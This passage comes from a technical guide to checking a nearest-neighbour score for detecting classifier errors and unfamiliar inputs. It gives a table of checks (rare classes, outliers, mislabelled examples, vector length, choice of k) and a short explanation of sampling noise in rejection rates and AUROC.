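| rare classes | compare the label agreement of correct predictions across classes | agreement falls with class size |
| extreme examples | remove the most isolated 1% of each class and recompute the scores | the ranking of held-out inputs changes noticeably |
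| wrong labels | inspect stored examples whose neighbours mostly carry another label, starting with hubs | many of the labels are wrong |
| packed training data | compare k-th neighbour distances of training and held-out examples, leaving out self-matches | held-out distances are clearly larger |
| vector length | correlate length with the score, and test some black, plain and noisy images | short vectors always look familiar, or blank images pass |
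| choice of k | recompute the scores with k halved and doubled | the AUROC for error detection changes markedly |

In a small class, the measured rejection rate can differ substantially from the true rate by chance. If a class has 100 held-out examples and a true rejection rate of 5%, the measured rate can easily fall between 1% and 9%. A low ratio in the first check does not prove that the score is useless, because small differences in distance can still rank inputs correctly. The AUROC on labelled held-out predictions measures how well the distances separate errors from correct predictions. To test whether they also identify unfamiliar inputs, the user needs real examples of what the system might encounter.
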